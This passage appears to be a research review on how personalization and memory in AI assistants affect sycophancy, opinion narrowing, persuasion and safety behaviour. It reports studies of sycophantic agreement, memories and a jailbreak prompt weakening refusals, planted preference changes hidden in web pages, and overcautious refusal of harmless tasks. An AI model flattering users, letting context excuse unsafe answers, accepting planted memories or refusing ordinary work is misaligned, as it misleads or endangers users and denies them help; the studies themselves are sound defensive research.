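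OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. That is a fair argument for personalization, but training a system to learn each user's taste from the same ratings would still reward flattery. Neither the simulation nor the GPT‑4o episode shows that people's preferences changed. To find out, researchers would have to measure what people want before and after months of use, ideally with questions the assistant had no part in.

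### The filter bubble claim

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences (2026)* raises the concern that a personalized system will keep confirming what users already think, an effect known as a filter bubble. The paper suggests that this effect could be stronger than in recommender systems, because a language model also analyses and summarises information for the user. But pooled training may narrow opinion too. The paper cites a study in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after prolonged use of a language model.

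The claim that sycophancy narrows people's views has three steps: the assistant's answers become narrower, the person therefore encounters fewer opposing views overall, and their own views then narrow or harden. Most of the evidence is about the first step.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, took 1,000 preferences from real chatbot conversations and wrote open-ended questions on related subjects. If someone liked Python for one kind of program, for instance, the question might ask for a programming language for a different purpose. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those that were equivalent for practical purposes, and calculated the entropy:

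$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$. Ten answers split 5–3–2 have an entropy of 1.49 bits, while an 8–1–1 split has only 0.92, although both contain three kinds of answer.

Across six models and five memory systems, memory lowered entropy by an average of 34.1%. All ten answers were equivalent for about 34% of questions with memory, compared with 6% without it. Giving the models the complete conversation history barely changed average entropy, so the drop seems to come mainly from how memory systems select and condense information. Some narrowing is useful, since a person who likes Python may want to keep using it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that whether a preference applies to a new question is sometimes debatable.

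Wang and colleagues tested whether personalized advice left out options that would have been useful to the user. GPT-5.4 included 87.4% of the useful options without personal context and 34.2% with a profile. Age, gender and health affected which ones it omitted. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the average effect of a profile was only 5.5 points in a regression in the same paper.

*Generative Echo Chamber? (2024)* comes closer to measuring what people see. It reports two experiments comparing web search with conversational search, in which a language model answers questions. People who used conversational search asked more questions that favoured their existing view and saw more one-sided information. A model that reinforced the user's opinion made this worse, while adding references or using a model that challenged the user helped little. Part of the narrowing therefore came from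 the questions people chose to ask, which changing the assistant's memory wouldn't fix.

A direct test would randomly assign people to a personalized or an unpersonalized assistant for several months and let them use it freely. Researchers would record the arguments and sources people saw, in the assistant and elsewhere, since someone with a one-sided assistant may still read a newspaper with varied views. They would also test how well people could explain the opposing case and whether their opinions had moved apart.

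### Does personalization make political persuasion stronger?

An assistant could also use what it knows about someone to change their mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which language models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The models received information about a person's opinions, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, through the prompt, fine-tuning or a reward model.

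Personalization increased the change in opinion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalization method added more than 1 point. A basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling the model to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

This is good evidence that giving a model someone's demographics and initial opinion adds little in a single political conversation. An unpersonalized model also gets information about the person as they talk, which may reduce the benefit of a profile. The conversations averaged nine minutes, so the results may not apply to an assistant that has someone's trust and months of their history. Results also vary by task. *Tailored to you* cites a 2024 study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive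 than generic ones.

### Five days of personalized advice

In the Google DeepMind trial of 992 people, each day's conversation was about relationships. Over the five days, people felt closer to the model and found it more competent and useful, and these changes were about the same with and without personalization. The differences were narrower:

- **Following advice:** On the first day, people with personalized models were less inclined to follow the advice. This was true even in the memory group, whose model had nothing to remember yet, so the instructions to personalize may have been responsible. The survey group then caught up faster than the unpersonalized group.
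- **Asking other people:** By the end, people in the unpersonalized and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. The survey group didn't show this decline. Its difference from the unpersonalized group was statistically significant for experts but not for friends.
- **Disclosure:** The number of personal details people shared rose by about 0.25 a day in the memory group and 0.16 in the unpersonalized group. The memory group didn't report sharing more, and the difference in average disclosure just missed significance after correction.

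Every participant used a chatbot, so some of the changes attributed to repeated use could come from answering the same survey every day. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they may have missed smaller effects that could still matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The trial lasted five days, which is too short to show what happens when an assistant has months of memories, whether people's preferences slowly change, or whether feeling less comfortable asking friends leads anyone to stop asking them. Because its topics were assigned, it can't test for a political filter bubble. It also didn't separate personalization from sycophancy, so it can't show how people respond to a personalized assistant that sometimes disagrees with them.

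### Comparing remedies

One simple rule is to use a profile to adjust an answer's style but not its content. This would let the nurse's assistant keep answers short without endorsing her belief that a diet cures migraines. But some facts about a user change the right answer, such as whether she is pregnant when she asks which painkiller to take. A better rule would let the model use relevant facts about the user, but not the user's opinions, to work out what is true. A developer could have the model decide the content first and then adapt the wording.

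No study described here tests that rule directly. The closest is a self-check by Wang and colleagues, in which the model considers whether the profile and memories are necessary before it answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores were:

| Score out of 100 (higher is better) | No personal context | Profile and memory | With the self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 99.4 | 21.5 | 81.0 |
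| Including useful options | 71.3 | 22.1 | 36.3 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 55.1 | 0.4 | 21.0 |

The self-check removed most of the irrelevant details but restored much less of the lost range and independence. In the MemBubble tests, an instruction to give diverse answers had little effect. Rewording the question helped, but answers generated with memory were still less varied than those generated without it.

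Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data for places where people reward unwarranted agreement, then rebalancing the data before training. They also suggest restricting or leaving out the user's profile when a task calls for factual correction. Jain and colleagues propose comparing a personalized answer with one written without context, which could reveal a shift while the assistant is in use.

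The same comparison is a good test before release if the developer also checks the rate without context. GPT 4.1 Mini was sycophantic in 73% of cases without any information about the user, which would not show up if the developer measured only the difference. The developer should also run the test with the memory system that users will get, because Claude Sonnet 4 changed far more with a memory profile than with the original conversations, while Llama 4 Scout changed only with the conversations.

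## How personal context changes safety behaviour

An assistant that knows what a user believes may agree with them too readily. Knowing other things about the user, such as their job, hobbies or troubles, can also change which requests the assistant refuses and whether its advice is safe for that person.

### Why a harmless history weakens refusals

A model can use notes about the sender of a request to guess why they are asking. Suppose 20% of the people who send a certain request mean harm, and a particular hobby is four times as common among the rest. If a sender has the hobby, the chance that they mean harm falls from 20% to 6%. This reasoning is often good. For example, a nurse who asks about drug doses probably has a professional reason. It fails when a note merely concerns the same subject as the request. Money troubles don't make a request for help with fraud more innocent, and may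 even be a motive.

In one published example, notes about hiking led an assistant to treat a dangerous request as a question about campfires. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which reports the example, calls this failure intent legitimation. An instruction to tailor answers can add to the problem, because accommodating a particular user can conflict with the model's general rules.

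The PS-Bench benchmark tests a model on the same harmful requests with and without memory. The requests come from five existing safety tests and cover eight categories, such as abuse, self-harm and financial crime. The memories come from ordinary conversations by ten fictional users about work, hobbies and plans, and in the memory condition the model gets three of them with each request. The model is told to act as a personal assistant in both conditions, so that instruction alone can't explain a difference. An automatic judge counts an answer as harmful if it goes along with the request and gives details that would help someone carry it out.

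| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With memory (range across five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system, and some categories changed far more than average. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of self-harm requests without memory and 20–40% with it. Newer models may do better.

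### Which memories have the most effect

Guo and colleagues conclude that systems that store detailed records of events weaken refusals more than systems that store abstract notes. Mem0, which keeps more abstract notes, had the lowest rate of harmful answers with four of the five models. With the fifth, GPT-4o, A-Mem had the lowest rate, even though it stores detailed records. The systems also differ in other ways, so this is only moderate evidence that the level of detail causes the difference in refusals.

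The subject of the memories had a clearer effect. The researchers added conversations about a single theme, such as illness, loneliness or financial strain, to some users' histories. With GPT-4o, harmful answers became more common mainly in the categories that matched the theme. They stayed level or became rarer in the others, so a long history is not a problem in itself.

PS-Bench also includes 1,986 harmful requests adapted to the users' lives. In the main test, on Qwen3-235B, these succeeded about as often as the ordinary requests when the model had no memory, but much more often when it had memory. The increase was largest for a user who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and smallest for one who mostly discussed daily routines. These are only two fictional people, but the pattern is worrying because a harmful answer could do the most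 damage to someone in the first user's position.

In a simple remedy, the system checks whether any retrieved note could make the request seem more acceptable and, if so, adds a reminder not to use personal information to justify an unsafe answer. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced harmful answers from 28.7% to 19.6% for MemOS and from 29.7% to 24.1% for A-Mem. The model's recall of facts about users barely changed with MemOS but got noticeably worse with A-Mem. The 19.6% for MemOS is lower than the 23.1% for the model without memory, so the reminder probably makes the model more cautious in general as well as correcting its use of memories.

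### When personal context makes models more cautious

Some personal context has the opposite effect. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) tested models with tool access on 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. In one setup, a short description of the user's job and hobbies came before the task. In another, the description also said the user had a mental health condition.

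DeepSeek 3.2's average score for completing harmful tasks fell from 38.9% without a description of the user to 32.1% with one, and to 29.2% when the description mentioned a mental health condition. But models also refused more harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them without a description, 38.1% with one, and 46.0% with one that mentioned the condition. Someone who mentions their mental health could therefore get less help with ordinary work.

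Mentioning the condition had a modest effect that was often not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The effect was also fragile, because when Yildirim added a standard jailbreak prompt, DeepSeek 3.2 scored above 83% on the harmful tasks regardless of what information it was given about the user.

The two studies' results may differ because of how relevant the personal context was to the task. Yildirim's description had nothing to do with the tasks, so it offered no innocent explanation for them. The memory systems in PS-Bench retrieve notes related to the request, which are the notes most likely to make it seem innocent. The studies also used different models and kinds of task, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

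### Advice that is safe for some people and dangerous for others

Safety involves more than refusing harmful requests. Advice to skip breakfast before exercise is harmless for most people but can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin, and a model can't adjust its advice without that information.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) measured how user context changes safety ratings by keeping the answers fixed and varying only the information about the user given to a judge model. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. The judge rated the answers at about 5 out of 7 ("safe") without a profile, but at about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with the profile of a highly vulnerable user.

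Including up to five facts about the user in the question raised the score for highly vulnerable users to almost 4, but didn't close the gap. No experts checked the ratings, and a judge might mark an answer down simply because the profile describes someone in difficulty.

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of giving the user's profile to the model itself. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, money and relationships, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic. Each combines a question with up to ten facts about the user, including age, finances and mental health. GPT-4o, which always received the profile, rated answers from 1 to 5 on how well they recognised risks, showed empathy and fitted the user's situation.

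Across six models, the average score rose from 2.79 without the profile to 4.00 with it. Part of this gain is built into the measure, because a model can't tailor its answer to a situation it has no information about. But scores for recognising risks also rose for all six models, so tailoring doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Some facts helped much more than others. In a sample of 1,000 scenarios, the average was 3.12 without any facts about the user, 3.97 with only their mental health and 3.33 with only their gender. The most useful facts are among the most sensitive, so using them conflicts with privacy.

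An assistant can ask for the personal facts it needs at the time instead of storing them. RAISE, a system by Wu and colleagues, lets the model ask the user questions until it judges that it has enough information to answer safely. This raised the average score from 2.86 to 3.56. RAISE also searches in advance for the most useful order of questions in example scenarios, then follows the examples closest to the user's request. This raised the score to 3.77, with an average of 2.7 questions per user, so most of the improvement came from asking questions rather than from planning their order.

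*CASTLE* (2026) tests personalized safety for students in Chinese and English, and *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tests it in models that process images. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a guardrail that reads a user's profile and conversation history, writes safety criteria for that person and applies them while an agent works.

### Telling a change of mind from tampering

If true memories can weaken refusals, an attacker might do the same by planting false ones. Suppose the nurse's assistant has noted that she wants detailed medical explanations, and then reads in its input that she now wants short ones without warnings. She may have changed her mind, or want short answers only at work, or be joking. Or someone may have hidden that text in a web page the assistant read. Accepting every such change would make the assistant easy to manipulate, but it can't keep adapting to her if it rejects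 them all.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit on rules that consider only where a statement came from and how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference. Against the most effective attacker, any such rule satisfies

$$P(\text{accept a planted change}) + P(\text{reject a real change}) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between planted and real changes on those two features, when the attacker imitates real changes as closely as possible. If $\delta$ is 0.3, a rule that rejects 10% of real changes must accept at least 60% of planted ones.

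Their system, CAPTURE, also considers the history of the user's preferences and asks the user when it is unsure. It stores lasting values, preferences for particular contexts and temporary goals separately, so that one remark about a weekend project can't overwrite a long-standing preference. In simulated conversations, the results were:

| Method | Real changes followed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
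| Favour recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Filter by source | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% |

An attacker who adapted to CAPTURE succeeded 24.7% of the time, and filtering by source was slightly more secure against this kind of attack. Better detection therefore reduces the risk from tampering but doesn't remove it, which is a reason to have some safety rules that memory can't change.

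### A fixed floor with personal choice above it

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, argue that personalization can make models more useful and represent more people's values, but can also exploit vulnerable users and reinforce their biases. They recommend a hierarchy of limits based on risk. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier paper from the same team, sets out three tiers:

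| Tier | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed restrictions | The model's provider, following the law | No terrorist content or threats of violence |
| Optional restrictions and requirements | The provider of the model or the application | Present several views on contentious topics |
| Personal preferences | The user | Use a sarcastic tone |

A lower tier can't override a higher one. A user could ask for a rude assistant, but not for one that helps with bomb-making.

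Writing such a rule down doesn't enforce it. In PS-Bench, nobody changed the rules, yet the memories still weakened the refusals. CAPTURE enforces its floor with a separate check. It writes several candidate answers and chooses the answer $y$ that maximises

$$\alpha\, r_p(y) - \beta\, r_s(y) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad r_s(y) \le \tau$$

where $r_p$ measures how well the answer suits the user, $r_s$ is its estimated risk, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, and $\tau$ is a limit that memory can't change. Suppose both weights are 1 and the limit is 0.3. An answer with a personal score of 0.9 and a risk of 0.5 has a total of 0.4, while one with a personal score of 0.5 and a risk of 0.2 has a total of 0.3. A plain weighted sum would choose the first answer, but the limit rules it out. If every candidate is over the limit, the system refuses. Low-quantile scoring, by contrast, makes risky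 answers less attractive without ruling them out.

The classifier that estimates risk never receives the user's memories, so they can't make it treat a dangerous answer as reasonable, but it also can't detect when ordinary advice is dangerous for a particular user. A system therefore needs a second check that uses personal context. The safest design would let that context only add caution, but this would deny the nurse information she needs for her work and could increase needless refusals like those Yildirim found. It seems better to keep the fixed floor narrow and let context make the system either more or less cautious above it.

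### Learning the floor from people who disagree

People with different goals may still agree about what is unsafe. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to recover this agreement from their choices. They write the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ as

$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

where $z$ is the hidden context, here the user's own goals. The shared part is $-K$ for an unsafe action and zero otherwise.

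If people compare sequences of ten actions, and the personal reward for each action lies between −1 and 1, the total personal rewards of two sequences can differ by at most 20. If $K$ is greater than 20, everyone prefers any safe sequence to any unsafe one, whatever their goals. Lin and Brown prove that a pooled reward model with unlimited data then also scores every safe sequence higher than every unsafe one, even though pooling can hide what people disagree about.

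But the pooled model also learns the majority's goals. In one simulation, most of the data came from users who wanted a robot to stay still, while a minority wanted it to move. The reward model learned to avoid unsafe areas, but it also overrated staying still. A developer who added this reward to a new task would bring in the majority's preference along with the safety rule.

Lin and Brown's method avoids this by learning behaviours instead of a single reward. An encoder similar to the one in VPL infers different users' goals from their choices, and the system learns a skill for each kind of goal. A second policy then combines these skills to carry out a new task. Since all the users avoid unsafe actions, the skills should too. In simulations, the method greatly reduced safety violations without labels for unsafe actions, and did about as well on the tasks as methods that had those labels.

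Most of these tests used simulated control tasks, with only a preliminary test on a task resembling those for language models. The assumption that people agree is also much more plausible for a robot avoiding a marked area than for a chatbot, because people can disagree about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, as they do on many of the divisive WildBench prompts.

### Who sets the floor?

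Under the three-tier proposal, the provider of a widely used model sets limits for every application built on it. Kirk and colleagues object that a few developers and researchers already make most such decisions, and they leave open who should decide. Basing the fixed restrictions on law gives them a public source, but laws differ between countries, and lawful advice can still be dangerous for a vulnerable person.

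Crowdsourced data could show where a provider's limits lack public support. The data alone can't settle what those limits should be, because someone has to choose whom to ask and how much agreement is enough. A majority may also overlook a danger that affects only a few people, such as those who take insulin, so the people most at risk need a say.
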